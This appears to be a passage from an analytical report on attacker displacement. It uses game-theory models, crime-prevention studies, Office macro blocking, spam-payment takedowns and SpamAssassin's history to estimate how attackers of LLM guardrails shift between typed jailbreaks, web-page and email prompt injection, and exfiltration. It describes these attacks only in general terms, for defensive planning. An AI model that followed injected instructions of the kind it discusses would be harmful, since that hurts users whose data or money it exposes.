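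| Unskilled attackers | 5 of 100 succeeded (5%) | 100 of 1,000 succeeded (10%) |

B is easier for both groups, so if the defender strengthens A and attackers switch to B, each group's success rate roughly doubles. The same thing could happen with an LLM if most records for one channel came from amateurs and most for another came from experts.

The formula has defenders. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) concluded that treating risk as some function of threat, vulnerability and consequence is a suitable framework. Another defender, Ezell, objected that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, reply that analysts can't consider knowledge that only the terrorists have.

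The three factors remain useful if the defender recalculates them for each possible defence. For a set of defences *D*, total expected harm is

*H*(*D*) = Σ *T<sub>i</sub>*(*D*) *V<sub>i</sub>*(*D*) *C<sub>i</sub>*

with *T*, *V* and *C* for threat, vulnerability and consequence in channel *i*. Cox's preferred method does this in two steps. It predicts the attacker's best response to each defence, then picks the defence with the best result. The hard part is estimating *T<sub>i</sub>*(*D*) for defences that nobody has tried.

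### Guarding a rare channel because of the harm

Defenders sometimes have good reason to protect a rare channel even if they expect no attackers to switch channels. In the three-channel example, typed attacks produce 24 times as many successes as email attacks before any defences are added (0.48 against 0.02 per attack). Defence spending should go to email first if a successful email attack does more than 24 times the damage of a successful typed one. That could easily be the case if a typed jailbreak produces offensive text and an email injection empties a company's bank account.

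The required ratio is far lower if attackers switch channels and, like thieves, want what the victim loses. If a successful email attack does twice as much harm and earns the attacker twice as much as one through either other channel, the undefended payoffs per attempt are 0.6 for typed text, 0.5 for web pages and 0.8 for email. To equalise them, the defender must spend about 32% of the budget on typed text, 16% on web pages and 52% on email, even though email accounts for only 5% of recorded attacks. The average harm is then 0.43 per attack, compared with 0.80 if the defender protects only typed text and every attacker switches to email.

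If no attackers switch channels, though, the 32/16/52 split allows about 2.6 times as much harm as protecting typed text alone. If email attacks do twice the damage, that is a good reason to guard email only when many attackers can and will use it. If they do 50 times the damage, the defender should guard email first even if few attackers would use it. Anthropic's decision to launch Fable 5 with nearly all biology queries blocked is consistent with the second case, where a defender accepts many false alarms because a single successful attack could be so harmful.

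Attackers don't always want to cause harm, so a defender should estimate separately how much an attack earns the attacker and how much it harms the victim. A spammer who uses hidden text to make an agent recommend a bad plumber earns the same commission whether the customer loses $50 or $5,000. Giving high-damage channels more protection still reduces harm, but these attackers choose their next channel based on what they can earn there.

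### Attackers who choose well but not perfectly

So far attackers have either stayed where they were or found the best channel. Quantal response is an intermediate model in which attackers choose better options more often, but not always. Yang and colleagues give the probability that an attacker chooses option *i* as

*q<sub>i</sub>* = *e*<sup>*λU<sub>i</sub>*</sup> / Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *e*<sup>*λU<sub>k</sub>*</sup>

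where *U<sub>i</sub>* is the attacker's expected payoff and the sum covers all the options. The parameter *λ* measures how strongly differences in payoff affect the choice. At *λ* = 0 the attacker chooses at random, and as *λ* goes to infinity the attacker always makes the best reply. An option that is worth one point more than another is *e<sup>λ</sup>* times as likely to be chosen, so the size of *λ* has meaning only relative to the units of payoff.

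In the three-channel example with all the money on typed text, if the payoff is the success rate and *λ* = 5, about 6% of attackers use typed text, 58% use web pages and 35% use email, for an average success rate of 0.44. With *λ* = 20, 88% use web pages and the average is 0.49. With *λ* = 0, a third of attackers use each channel, instead of the original 80%, 15% and 5%. Quantal response therefore describes attackers who misjudge their options. Attackers who stay with typed text out of habit, or because they can't reach the other channels, need a different model.

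Researchers have measured *λ* with an online game in which players choose one of eight gates, three of which have guards. Players see the reward, the penalty and the chance of a guard at each gate. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, defences designed for quantal response did better than the leading earlier method. Their data gave *λ* = 0.76, which means players were about twice as likely to choose a gate as one worth a point less.

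Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, then ran experiments in which 547 people played 11,102 games. The standard formula matched players' choices in only 8 of 100 sets of payoffs. A version that replaced expected payoff with a weighted sum of the guard probability, the reward and the penalty matched them in 51. Players gave the guard probability a lot of weight. Raising that probability by ten percentage points deterred them about as much as cutting the reward by 2.7 points.

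Nguyen and colleagues compared defences based on the new formula with a method called MATCH, which limits the defender's losses from an attacker's mistakes without trying to predict them. The new defences did significantly better in 13 of 22 sets of payoffs and significantly worse in one. They also beat defences designed for a perfect attacker when the players were current or former members of an Israeli intelligence unit, who chose more rationally than the online players. But all of these players could see the odds, while people attacking an LLM have to discover them by trial and error.

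A defence that allows for mistakes can also protect against a less obvious weakness in best-reply planning, which usually leaves several targets tied and assumes that an indifferent attacker picks the one the defender would prefer. In the three-channel example, the 48/35/17 split gives attackers a 34% chance of success on every channel. If a successful email attack does twice as much damage as the others and attackers care only about succeeding, a defender who assumes they will all choose typed text expects 0.34 units of harm per attack. The harm is 0.45 if attackers divide evenly among the channels and 0.68 if they all choose email.

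Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Best Response*, studied this problem in simulated computer networks with decoy machines. On a 16-machine network, the standard solution predicted a score of −76.9 for the defender but scored about −77.4 against attackers who followed quantal response. Planning for those attackers improved the result by 0.03 to 0.49 points, even when the defender had the wrong value of *λ*. With an older method of scoring the same software flaws, the gap was much larger, with a predicted score of −63.1 and an actual score of about −80.

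Planning for mistakes did slightly worse, by 0.12 to 0.24 points, against some attackers who concentrated on the single best target. Better attackers didn't always do more harm. On a smaller network, the defender's best possible score was −47.3 against a nearly random attacker, −51.2 against a moderately confused one and −48.9 against a perfect one. A nearly random attacker wastes many attempts, and a defender can steer a perfect attacker more reliably than a confused one.

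### Unknown payoffs and unlisted channels

To predict a best reply, a defender has to know what each attack is worth to the attacker. Pita and colleagues report that experts can help to supply these values, but that a game for an organisation like the air marshals may need thousands or hundreds of thousands of them. Developers of LLM guardrails have to estimate success rates in channels that attackers have barely used. If email attacks in the three-channel example succeed 80% of the time without defences, rather than the assumed 40%, they succeed 68% of the time under the 48/35/17 split, twice as often as the defender expected.

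Nobody can list every way to attack an LLM. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that any input could cause a violation. Earlier research on image classifiers usually limited attackers to small changes in an image, and automated methods could search for the worst one. Text offers no comparable limit and is much harder to search. Rando and colleagues note that people were still finding stronger attacks by hand than automated methods did. A developer's estimate of the attacker's best reply is therefore only the best attack found so far.

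A channel missing from the defender's plan can change which budget split is best. If the example had a fourth channel that the defender didn't know about, where half of attacks succeed, attackers who move would have a success rate of 0.50 under all three splits. Spending on web pages and email would no longer reduce that rate, and it would still take money away from typed text, where most of the other attackers remain. Putting the whole budget into typed text would then be the best of the three splits unless every attacker moves, in which case all three would do equally badly.

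Planning for a perfect attacker can also waste money on defences that ordinary attackers would never test, as the 48/35/17 split does if no attackers move to another channel. *Zero-Determinant Strategy in Stochastic Stackelberg Asymmetric Security Game* (2023) makes a related point about "stubborn" attackers, who keep to one strategy whatever the defender does. Because the defender can't influence them, the Stackelberg strategy may no longer be best.

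Supporters of best-reply planning have partial answers to these problems. Developers can pay skilled people to attack a finished guardrail, as in recent adaptive tests of LLM defences, and use the strongest attack found as an estimate of the best reply. They can also build protection that works on any channel. Brown and Cox similarly recommend that governments put less effort into guessing where terrorists will strike and more into helping power grids and other infrastructure survive an attack.

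For an LLM agent, this could mean requiring a person to approve every payment. If approval halves the damage from a successful attack, it does so whether the attack arrives through email, a web page or a channel nobody has listed, so the defender doesn't need to know how many attackers will switch channels. But the user also has to approve legitimate payments, and an agent that asks permission for everything saves little work.

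## The case that blocked attackers move only in part, and at a cost

In the three-channel example, the best budget split depends on how many attackers move when a guardrail blocks them. Supporters of the third view expect only some to move, so they think blocking a common attack is still worthwhile. Moving takes time, skill or money, and it can leave the attacker with fewer victims or a poorer result. For example, a jailbreak may get past a model's safeguards but make the model worse at the task.

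An attacker has a reason to move only if the new channel will earn back the cost of switching. Suppose switching costs *K* once, and each attempt afterwards costs *c* and has a probability *s* of earning *V*. An attacker who plans *n* attempts gains by moving if

*n*(*sV* − *c*) > *K*

If *K* is $300, *c* is $0.50, *s* is 10% and *V* is $20, each attempt earns $1.50 on average, so moving is profitable only for an attacker who plans more than 200 attempts. Now suppose a guardrail blocks 900 casual attackers who would each make 20 attempts and 100 professionals who would each make 1,000. Only the professionals move. They are 10% of the attackers but make 85% of the attempts, so the share of attacks that move is far above the 45% threshold in the three-channel example. A defender who counted attackers instead of attempts would wrongly conclude that the share was far below it.

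### Studies of crime prevention

Criminologists have studied displacement for more than 30 years, mostly to find out whether policing and better security prevent crime or only move it. A burglar who finds a street well guarded may try another street (spatial displacement), another time of day (temporal), another kind of target (target), another way into the house (tactical) or another crime (offence). An attacker who rewords a jailbreak or sends it through a different channel is making a tactical displacement, and one who switches to another company's model is making a target displacement.

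Protection can also reduce crime at unprotected places nearby, an effect called diffusion of benefits. Offenders may not know where the protection ends, or may decide the area is no longer worth the effort.

Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which means making a crime harder, riskier or less rewarding in the place where it happens. Many of the evaluations allowed more than one check for displacement. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* breaks the results down by type:

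| Type | Checks | Found displacement | Found diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 272 | 62 (23%) | 100 (37%) |
| Offence | 140 | 36 (26%) | 22 (16%) |
| Target | 80 | 26 (33%) | 19 (24%) |
| Tactical | 49 | 11 (22%) | 6 (12%) |
| Temporal | 31 | 11 (36%) | 5 (16%) |
| All | 572 | 146 (26%) | 152 (27%) |

Displacement was more common than diffusion in the 300 non-spatial checks (84 times versus 52), which cover the kinds of movement that matter most for LLMs. The two look equally common overall only because of the spatial checks.

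The percentages are shares of checks, so they don't mean that 26% of prevented crimes happened elsewhere. They are also rough. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, two reviewers recorded whether each evaluation had evidence "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, and many evaluations had designs too weak to give a confident answer.

For 13 of the evaluations, Guerette and Bowers could compare the crime that moved with the crime prevented. They used a measure called the weighted displacement quotient. If *A*, *B* and *C* are the numbers of crimes in the protected area, the area around it and a separate comparison area, before (0) and after (1) the measure began, then

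WDQ = (*B*<sub>1</sub>/*C*<sub>1</sub> − *B*<sub>0</sub>/*C*<sub>0</sub>) / (*A*<sub>1</sub>/*C*<sub>1</sub> − *A*<sub>0</sub>/*C*<sub>0</sub>)

Suppose crime falls from 100 to 60 in the protected area, rises from 100 to 110 around it and stays at 100 in the comparison area. The quotient is 0.1 / −0.4 = −0.25, so a quarter of the prevented crimes reappeared nearby. A score of −1 would mean that all of them did, and a positive score would mean diffusion. In the 13 evaluations, spatial displacement tended to be smaller than the reduction in crime, so on average the measures still reduced crime overall.

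Later reviews reached similar conclusions about policing. *Spatial Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) found 44 studies, 16 of which had enough data to combine. *Crime, place, policy, and politics* (Abt, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) reports the combined result as a ratio of 1.39 in favour of the policed areas, which means crime there ended up about 28% lower than if it had followed the trend in the comparison areas. Crime in neighbouring areas also fell slightly, though the change was not statistically significant.

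Braga, Turchan and colleagues (2019), in *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime*, reviewed 78 tests of extra policing at small high-crime places. Crime or disorder fell noticeably in 62 of them, and nearby places were more likely to benefit than to suffer. Telep and colleagues (2014), in *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, found that displacement was also uncommon when the protected area was a whole neighbourhood or larger. They identified 43 studies and combined the results of 20, none of which was a randomised trial.

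Abt and colleagues looked at 17 systematic reviews, including these, and concluded that measures aimed at particular places don't substantially displace crime to nearby areas. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 17 independent reviews would be, because several of them include the same studies. But five of 15 street-lighting studies that looked for displacement found some, and Braga and colleagues mention a recent policing study that found a modest amount.

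Offenders often don't move or change methods because they know only a few places and ways to commit a crime. In interviews that Bennett and Wright published in 1984, 43% of burglars said they would look for another opportunity if something stopped them from committing a burglary. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing expects more displacement among career criminals, people who offend for money, and people with familiar alternatives close by. A fraud gang has much more reason to learn a new technique than a bored user who pastes a jailbreak from a forum.

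Evidence on tactical displacement is thin, and most of the 49 checks came from studies whose designs couldn't measure it reliably. One exception is a scheme that blocked access to the backs of houses. After a delay, burglars entered more often through the front or by other routes. Burglary in the area still fell substantially, so many of the blocked burglaries weren't replaced by break-ins through the front.

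### Metal detectors and hostage-taking

US airports installed metal detectors in 1973. *Testing a rational choice model*, a study of hijackings before 1986, found that new attempts became less likely once metal detectors and police at passenger checkpoints made hijackers more likely to get caught. But a fall in hijackings doesn't show what would-be hijackers did instead.

*The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) examined several kinds of transnational terrorist attack together, using quarterly data from 1968 to 1988. Enders and Sandler used vector autoregression, which predicts the number of attacks of each kind from earlier numbers of every kind. They added a term for each of six policies to estimate how attacks changed once the policy began. Metal detectors reduced hijackings and incidents involving diplomats, but kidnappings, assassinations and barricade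 missions (seizing a building and holding hostages) all increased.

The University of Alabama's *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources*, an account of Enders's research, describes the substitution as one for one. Hijackings fell, but the total number of terrorist incidents didn't. In the earlier formula *B*(1 − *ds*), *ds* would then be about 1 and the number of incidents prevented about zero.

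The result is uncertain because every airport passenger faced the new checks, which left no comparable group without them, and other events in the 1970s could have affected terrorism too. Incident counts are also a poor measure of harm, since a hijacked airliner may hold hundreds of people and a kidnapping may involve one. These attackers would plausibly move more readily than burglars because they belonged to organised groups, had a lasting political motive and could gain hostages or publicity in several ways. Someone who evaluated the metal detectors by hijackings alone would have missed the displacement, and a developer who counts only attacks through the guarded channel would make the same mistake.

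### Microsoft's block on Office macros

In a more recent case, the attackers mostly wanted money and could change methods without leaving their desks. For years they had emailed Office documents containing macros, small programs that can install malicious software when the victim opens the document and allows them to run. Microsoft announced in October 2021 that it would disable an old type of Excel macro by default, and in February 2022 that it would do the same for the more common VBA macros in files from the internet. It began introducing the changes in 2022, withdrew the VBA block in July after customers complained, and restored it the same month.

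The security company Proofpoint counts email campaigns, each of which may include many messages. Its *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* reports that use of the two types of macro fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. According to Computer Weekly, Proofpoint counted just under 70 campaigns using VBA macros in October 2021 and about 21 in June 2022.

Many attackers switched to container files, such as disk images and compressed archives. Windows marks files from the internet, and Office uses the mark to decide which macros to block, but a file inside a container could reach the victim without it. Early on, the Center for Internet Security's *Cyber Threat Actors Evading MOTW for Malware Delivery* described the switch as limited to a small set of attackers, but it soon spread. TechRadar's *Microsoft blocked malicious macros, but hackers have found another way*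 reports that Proofpoint saw container file use rise by about 175% from October 2021. Use of Windows shortcut files, which can also start malicious software, rose by 1,675%, and ten groups that Proofpoint tracked had adopted them.

Wixey found the same pattern in *Are threat actors turning to archives and disk images as macro usage dwindles?*, using data from Sophos, another security company. Detections of common Office formats fell while attacks using archives and disk images rose, so the move wasn't limited to Proofpoint's customers.

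None of these figures is a total, so they don't show whether attacks as a whole rose or fell. The size of a 175% rise depends on the starting number. VBA campaigns fell by about 48 a month. If 27 campaigns a month had used container files in October 2021, a 175% rise would have added about 47 and replaced nearly all of the loss. If only ten had, it would have replaced a little over a third. Adding the rise in shortcut files wouldn't give a total either, because attackers often put a shortcut inside a container and the same campaign would be counted twice.

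Campaign counts also don't measure how many people an attack infected. A victim has to open a container and then the file inside it, and some will stop at the extra step. Microsoft's block may therefore have reduced infections even if every group moved. The figures do show that attackers moved quickly. TechRadar dates the surge in shortcut files to February 2022, the month Microsoft announced the VBA block, so some attackers seem to have prepared before the block reached most users.

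### Resources that many attacks share

Attackers could replace macros quickly because they had plenty of other file types to choose from. A defender can do better by finding something that many attacks depend on and attackers struggle to replace. Savage (2013), a computer scientist who studied the economics of spam, looked for the resources that most affected spammers' profits and cost the most to replace.

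*Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011), a study that Savage worked on, traced how spam for medicines, fake luxury goods and pirated software made money. The researchers collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam between August and October 2010, followed the links to online shops and made over 100 purchases. Most spammers earned commission from a sales programme that ran the shops and arranged payment and delivery, so spammers who sent very different emails could depend on the same bank.

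Levchenko and colleagues judged each resource by what it would cost to replace and how much revenue the business would lose in the meantime. By that standard, payment was the weakest point:

| Resource | Alternatives | What replacing it took |
|---|---|---|
| Domain name | About 900 accredited registrars | Often under $1 each in bulk |
| Web hosting | Thousands of companies and millions of hijacked computers | As little as $30 a month for hosting that ignored complaints |
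| Card payments | Few banks willing to take the business | Set-up fees and days or weeks of delay |

Three banks handled payments for over 95% of the goods advertised in the spam. This is an estimate, because the researchers had bank details for only 76 purchases and assumed that each sales programme used the same bank for all its shops. Their purchases mostly supported the assumption. When they placed more orders over the next four months, many programmes still used the same bank, and others had switched to banks the researchers had already identified. Several large medicine programmes had moved to the only new bank, which was in Azerbaijan.

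Levchenko and colleagues proposed that banks that issue cards to Western customers refuse certain payments to the banks serving spammers. Investigators could make a few test purchases and update the list of spammers' banks faster than a spammer could open a new account. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) doubted that closing the three banks would end spam, because spammers had recovered from serious setbacks before.

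Both were partly right. One of the main banks, in Latvia, closed nearly all of these accounts in February 2011, and sales programmes moved to banks in other countries. From November 2011, companies whose products the shops were copying systematically made test purchases, identified the accounts that received the money and complained to the card network. In nearly every case the account disappeared within 30 days.

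Researchers continued placing orders until 2012 to see what happened after an account went out of use. Complaints mainly forced programmes to change banks. The programme's next successful sale went through a different bank 69% of the time if someone had complained about the account, and 45% of the time if nobody had. The share of cases with no further successful purchase hardly differed, at 21% and 18% respectively.

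Moving was expensive, though. Banks held back part of a shop's takings as security, and a programme that lost its account could forfeit more than $1 million. Some programmes tried to keep investigators out by asking new customers for photo identification. One spammer who worked on commission complained that only about 10% of orders were now going through. Other programmes sold generic medicines instead of branded ones, which gave the brand's owner less to complain about but may have put off customers who knew only the brand. Programmes probably had little room for such losses. By Savage's figures, costs took about 84% of a sales programme's revenue and left 16% as profit, so a rise in costs of about a fifth would have wiped out the profit.

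Sellers of pirated software were affected most. The researchers made no more successful purchases after 6 of 16 lost accounts when there had been complaints, compared with 8 of 44 when there had been none. The numbers are small, and a shop that had learned to spot test buyers would look closed to the researchers. But the sellers' messages also suggest that shops closed. One programme told its spammers that it was closing while it looked for a new bank, and a forum user wrote that "all OEM affiliate programs have closed", meaning those selling pirated software. Savage told Krebs on Security (2012) that a single software company had achieved this by pursuing the banks behind every test purchase of its products.

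Medicine sellers withstood the complaints better. Their market was larger and more profitable, and the complaints covered less of it. Two programmes that sold software also survived by dropping the complaining company's products and selling other companies' instead. Pressure on a shared resource works best when it covers every attacker and continues after they move.

The effect of a block also depends on who controls the resource attackers need. In *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing*, McCoy describes how payment companies serving counterfeiters later built systems to filter out test purchases and shared blacklists of suspected investigators. BuzzFeed News' *Two-Card Monte* found that Visa and Mastercard, which earn a percentage of every sale, kept processing payments for thousands of businesses with records of fraud or other misconduct.

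A resource can also be essential but easy to replace. Researchers bought 120,000 fake Twitter accounts from 27 dealers for about $5,000 and used them to help Twitter find and suspend millions more. Immediately afterwards, 90% of the new accounts they bought didn't work. Two weeks later, only 50% of new purchases didn't work, and prices hadn't changed. An AI company that suspends an abusive user's account may get a similarly short benefit if the user can cheaply open another.

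Defenders of LLM agents may do better to block what an attack needs after it has deceived the model. An attacker who uses an injected instruction to steal files needs a way to send them out, whether the instruction arrived in an email or on a web page. If the agent can send data only to addresses its user has approved, the attacker also has to get around that limit. The limit doesn't help against an instruction to delete the files, so its value depends on how many attacks need to send data out.

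### Why online attackers may move more

The crime studies probably underestimate how much displacement happens online. They look mostly at neighbouring streets, where offenders who move are most likely to go because they know the area. Distance matters little to someone attacking an LLM, who can open a rival company's chatbot in another browser tab. Skill is still a limit, since an attacker who can write a persuasive prompt may not know how to plant instructions in a shared document. But a blocked spammer could buy a new domain name for less than a dollar, while a burglar has to search for a new target in person.

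Short studies can miss displacement too. Burglars took time to switch to front doors, and only a few attackers moved to container files at first. A developer who measures attacks for two weeks after releasing a guardrail may stop before attackers have found a way round it. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing also points out that offenders can move to places where researchers have no data. An AI company has the same problem when attackers leave for another company's model, because its own records look the same whether they switched or gave up.

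The risk of punishment is lower online as well. Extra police may protect nearby streets because offenders fear arrest and don't know where the patrols end. An anonymous user risks little when a chatbot refuses a request, and can try the next channel at once. This spillover protection, called diffusion of benefits, should therefore be weaker online unless the developer also detects and bans persistent attackers.

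The biggest difference from burglary may be that one person can work out a new jailbreak and post it for everyone, whereas each burglar has to learn a new way into a house. If a jailbreak takes $10,000 of work to develop and 1,000 people use it, the cost is $10 each. In the opening example, casual attackers gave up because switching cost $300 and they planned only 20 attempts. At $10, they would expect to earn $30 from those attempts, so they would move too. A guardrail that seems to stop amateurs may therefore lose much of its effect as soon as someone publishes a way around it.

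Many attackers can use the same prompt, but copying helps much less with a resource that each attacker has to obtain separately, such as a bank account. A thousand illegal shops putting their sales through one account would attract attention, and a complaint that closed the account would stop them all.

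## What spammers did when filters caught their methods

Spam is a good place to look for attackers who switch methods easily, because spammers can disguise a message in a new way by changing some code, which is easier than persuading a bank to open a new account. Email providers, security companies and researchers have kept records of spam since the late 1990s that show how long particular tricks lasted once filters began to catch them.

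### Two tricks at Hotmail

Microsoft trained its first spam filters on mail that 20 users had sorted by hand, then left the filters unchanged for many months. Words such as "free" and "money" continued to identify spam for a long time because few people used filters, so spammers had little reason to avoid those words. As filters spread, spammers began hiding the words from the software while keeping them readable to people.

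Two of the spammers' tricks relied on HTML, the code that controls how an email program displays a message. Spammers could replace a letter with its numeric code, which the program turns back into the letter on screen. They could also put an invisible comment in the middle of a word such as "free", so that the filter received two fragments while the reader saw the whole word. Researchers who worked on Hotmail's filters reported that 5% of the spam sent to the service in 2003 used letter codes and 7% used comments or similar tags to break up words.

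Ordinary senders almost never encode a normal letter, so a simple rule can catch letter codes. Spammers stopped using these codes soon after Hotmail and other providers began looking for them, and the share of spam containing them fell to 0% in 2004. Spammers could break up words in many ways, some of them hard to detect, and the share of spam with broken words rose to 15%.

These figures fit the prediction of best-reply planning, but they don't track individual spammers. Those who gave up letter codes may have switched to breaking up words, found another trick or stopped spamming. Letter codes fell by five percentage points while broken words rose by eight, so spammers who gave up letter codes can't account for the whole increase unless they sent more mail than before.

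Spammers could learn a lot about Hotmail's filters by opening accounts there and sending themselves test messages until one got through. Some watched their test accounts during a mailing and changed the messages in response. The Hotmail researchers found that some filtering techniques worked well on years of stored mail, but spammers adapted to them within a week of deployment. Stored mail is a poor test of a new filter because its senders had never encountered that filter.

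It is less clear whether spam was getting harder to catch. In a series of tests supported by the US government, filters did about equally well on old and new mail. But filters trained on recent spam did much better than those trained on mail even a few weeks older. The Hotmail researchers couldn't tell whether spammers were making progress or only rotating from one trick to another.

Spammers seem to have started using more tricks in each message. Notes on a 2004 talk by Geoff Hulten of Microsoft, on a wiki run by Apache, the foundation behind the free spam filter SpamAssassin, list an average of 1.33 tricks per message in 2003 and 1.73 a year later. The share of spam with links to respectable websites, which spammers added to confuse filters, rose from nothing to 10%. This supports the view that moving takes effort, but only weakly, because a spammer who has programmed a trick once can add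 it to a million messages with almost no extra effort.

### Twelve years of spam and six filters

The Hotmail figures cover two tricks over one year. *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* (Calais Guerra, Guedes and colleagues, 2010) compared six releases of SpamAssassin on 2.2 million spam messages from 1998 to early 2010. The messages came from the Spam Archive, a collection of mail sent to trap addresses.

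Each SpamAssassin rule detects one feature of spam, such as a misspelling of "Viagra", and adds to the message's score. The filter treats the message as spam if the total passes a threshold, usually 5. With each release, the developers wrote new rules and dropped those that no longer seemed useful. By July 2003, they had dropped 347 of the 655 rules in the October 2002 release and added 283 others.

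For each message, Calais Guerra and colleagues found the release with the most matching rules. Release 3.2.0, from January 2007, was the best match for more than 65% of the spam sent in 2006 but less than 30% of that sent in 2007. Apart from the oldest, which had no earlier release to compete with, the releases did best on spam from the year before they came out. The researchers concluded that developers write rules for spam they have already seen, and that spammers start to drop those tactics as soon as the rules appear.

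The drop in 2007 may exaggerate how quickly spammers reacted. In *A Study on Evolution of Email Spam Over Fifteen Years*, Wang, Irani and Pu used a later version of the same archive and reported that its owner traced a surge of mail in 2006 to a single trap with a wildcard address, which accepts mail for many different names. He disabled the trap after 2006 because most of what it caught duplicated other spam. If a few large campaigns sent most of the mail in that trap, disabling it would have changed the archive's spam in 2007 even if spammers kept using the same methods.

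Spammers also abandon tricks for reasons unrelated to filters. Developers write rules for tricks that are common at the time, and a trick that is unusually common one year tends to be less common the next, so the rules would tend to match less spam over time even if spammers never reacted to them. To separate this ordinary turnover from a reaction to the filter, researchers would need a group of spammers whose mail never went through SpamAssassin or a similar filter.

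The record for single rules is mixed. These are some of the features that became rarer or more common after SpamAssassin began to detect them:

| Feature | Rule introduced | Share of spam before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid message identifier in Outlook's format | 2003 | 23% | 1% |
| Invalid date | 2002 | 23% | 4% |
| Subject line all in capitals | 2002 | 13% | 1% |
| Illegal characters in the subject line | 2003 | 1% | 5% |
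| Sending computer gives a numeric address as its name | 2007 | 2% | 9% |
| Drug name in the sender's name | 2009 | 1% | 8% |

Invalid dates and identifiers helped filters detect spam but didn't help sell anything, so spammers lost nothing by correcting them. Spammers selling drugs had more reason to keep the drug's name visible. Numeric names may have become more common because spammers were sending more mail through hijacked home computers, which often use such names.

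A trick can become more common after SpamAssassin starts detecting it without getting past the filter, because SpamAssassin still adds points for it and the message may still fail. A trick can also decline for reasons other than SpamAssassin's rules. HTML tricks for disguising words began to decline at the end of 2003, but SpamAssassin had no rules for them until June 2004. Other filters, such as Hotmail's, may have started the decline.

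### Rules for common spam

Calais Guerra and colleagues also sorted the messages into four groups according to which releases caught them. They ran only the rules about a message's content, without the lists of known spam senders that a working filter would also use. The descriptions in the left-hand column are informal:

| Kind of spam | Share of messages | Caught in 2002 | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2007 | 2009 |
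|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic spam | 41% | 57% | 79% | 83% | 88% | 98% | 97% |
| Main kind from about 2004 | 36% | 7% | 6% | 2% | 22% | 100% | 99% |
| Kind that grew from 2007 | 12% | 18% | 20% | 1% | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Mostly early spam, rarely caught | 11% | 17% | 15% | 2% | 2% | 33% | 0% |

Calais Guerra and colleagues inferred that SpamAssassin's developers wrote rules mainly for kinds of spam that made up at least 10% of the total. The kind that took over in about 2004 had rules in the first release after the year when it passed 10%. The kind that grew from 2007 had made up less than 10% of each year's spam until then, and the next release caught all of it. The rarely caught spam had fallen below 10% in 2001, before the oldest of the six releases, and none of the six had good rules for it.

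That would be frequency-based prioritisation, but the evidence for the threshold is weak. It comes from the timing of only a few groups, and nothing in the study suggests that the developers had a number in mind. The sorting also produces part of the result by itself, because it groups messages by which releases caught them. But it doesn't account for a group's growth before the release that caught it, so the general pattern is more convincing than the 10% figure.

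The policy worked fairly well. The 2007 and 2009 releases caught nearly all of the two largest groups, which together made up 77% of the messages. The main weakness was delay. The kind of spam that became most common in about 2004 mostly got past the content rules until January 2007, so a company that relied on those rules alone would have waited more than two years for protection against it.

Spammers often kept using methods that filters could catch. The kind of spam that became dominant in about 2004 still made up almost half of the total in 2010, although SpamAssassin had been able to catch it for three years. Classic spam, which even the oldest release caught more than half the time, still made up about 20%. Calais Guerra and colleagues suggest that some of these spammers relied on old mailing software or believed that their methods still worked. Others may have found enough recipients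 without a good filter. A planner who assumed that every spammer would switch to the most effective method would have stopped guarding against most of the spam sent in 2010.

### When developers drop old rules

A spam trick may be rare because the filter catches it. Suppose a rule is so effective that only one spam message in 10,000 still uses the trick it detects. The rule now blocks almost nothing, so a developer who ranks rules by how much spam they catch would delete it to save computing time. The trick would then work again, and spammers could go back to it.

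Spammers may have returned to old methods after SpamAssassin's developers dropped some of its rules. Between January 2007 and June 2009, the developers removed 253 rules and added 92. The older release had caught a third of the rarely caught spam, and the newer one caught none. In 2010, the share of spam that matched the older release best was rising again, and Calais Guerra and colleagues suspect that spammers had noticed the gap. They warn that a filter designed for the newest spam can let old spam back in, and they propose running old and new filters together.

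Dalvi and colleagues found this cycle in their simulation, where a spammer could reuse old words once the filter had learned to ignore them. The evidence from real spam is weaker, because the increase was small and recent, and spam from people who had never updated their software would look much the same. Still, keeping an old rule does little harm if it rarely flags legitimate mail, and false alarms are a better reason than age to delete one.

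### How much of spam changes

Terry Sullivan argued in 2004 that the volatility of spam was a myth and that spam evolves slowly. According to Calais Guerra and colleagues, he ran SpamAssassin's rules on 2,500 messages and used principal component analysis to condense the results into two measures, which together kept 86% of the original information. The measure that held 70% stayed stable over time, while the one that held 16% changed.

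His data came from Juntunen (2004), who ran all the spam he had received since late 2000, about 12,000 messages, through one release of SpamAssassin. One man's inbox may not be typical. A single release also can't detect tricks that its rules don't describe, so the method would miss some of the newest changes.

Calton Pu and Steve Webb found much more turnover in 2006, when they tracked features of spam in the archive that Calais Guerra and colleagues later used. Irwin and Friedman, in *Spam Construction Trends*, give their results for 495 SpamAssassin tests and set them beside results from their own collection of 169,274 messages, most of them from 2003 to 2007:

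| Trend | Pu and Webb | Irwin and Friedman |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction: the feature fell to zero or nearly zero | 48% | 51% |
| Co-existence: the feature persisted | 13% | 31% |
| Complex: the feature fluctuated or mixed the other trends | 39% | 18% |

Both studies found that about half of the features died out, but the agreement is partly luck. Pu and Webb hadn't published their exact rules for sorting features, so Irwin and Friedman wrote their own, which also count a feature as extinct if it was absent for nearly the whole period. Pu and Webb also had far more data, with about 39,000 messages for each month compared with Irwin and Friedman's 3,400 or so.

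Sullivan's result is compatible with both. Pu and Webb gave every feature equal weight, whether it appeared in a fifth of all spam or hardly any, while Sullivan measured how much whole messages differed. Spammers can adopt and drop many rare tricks without changing the typical message much.

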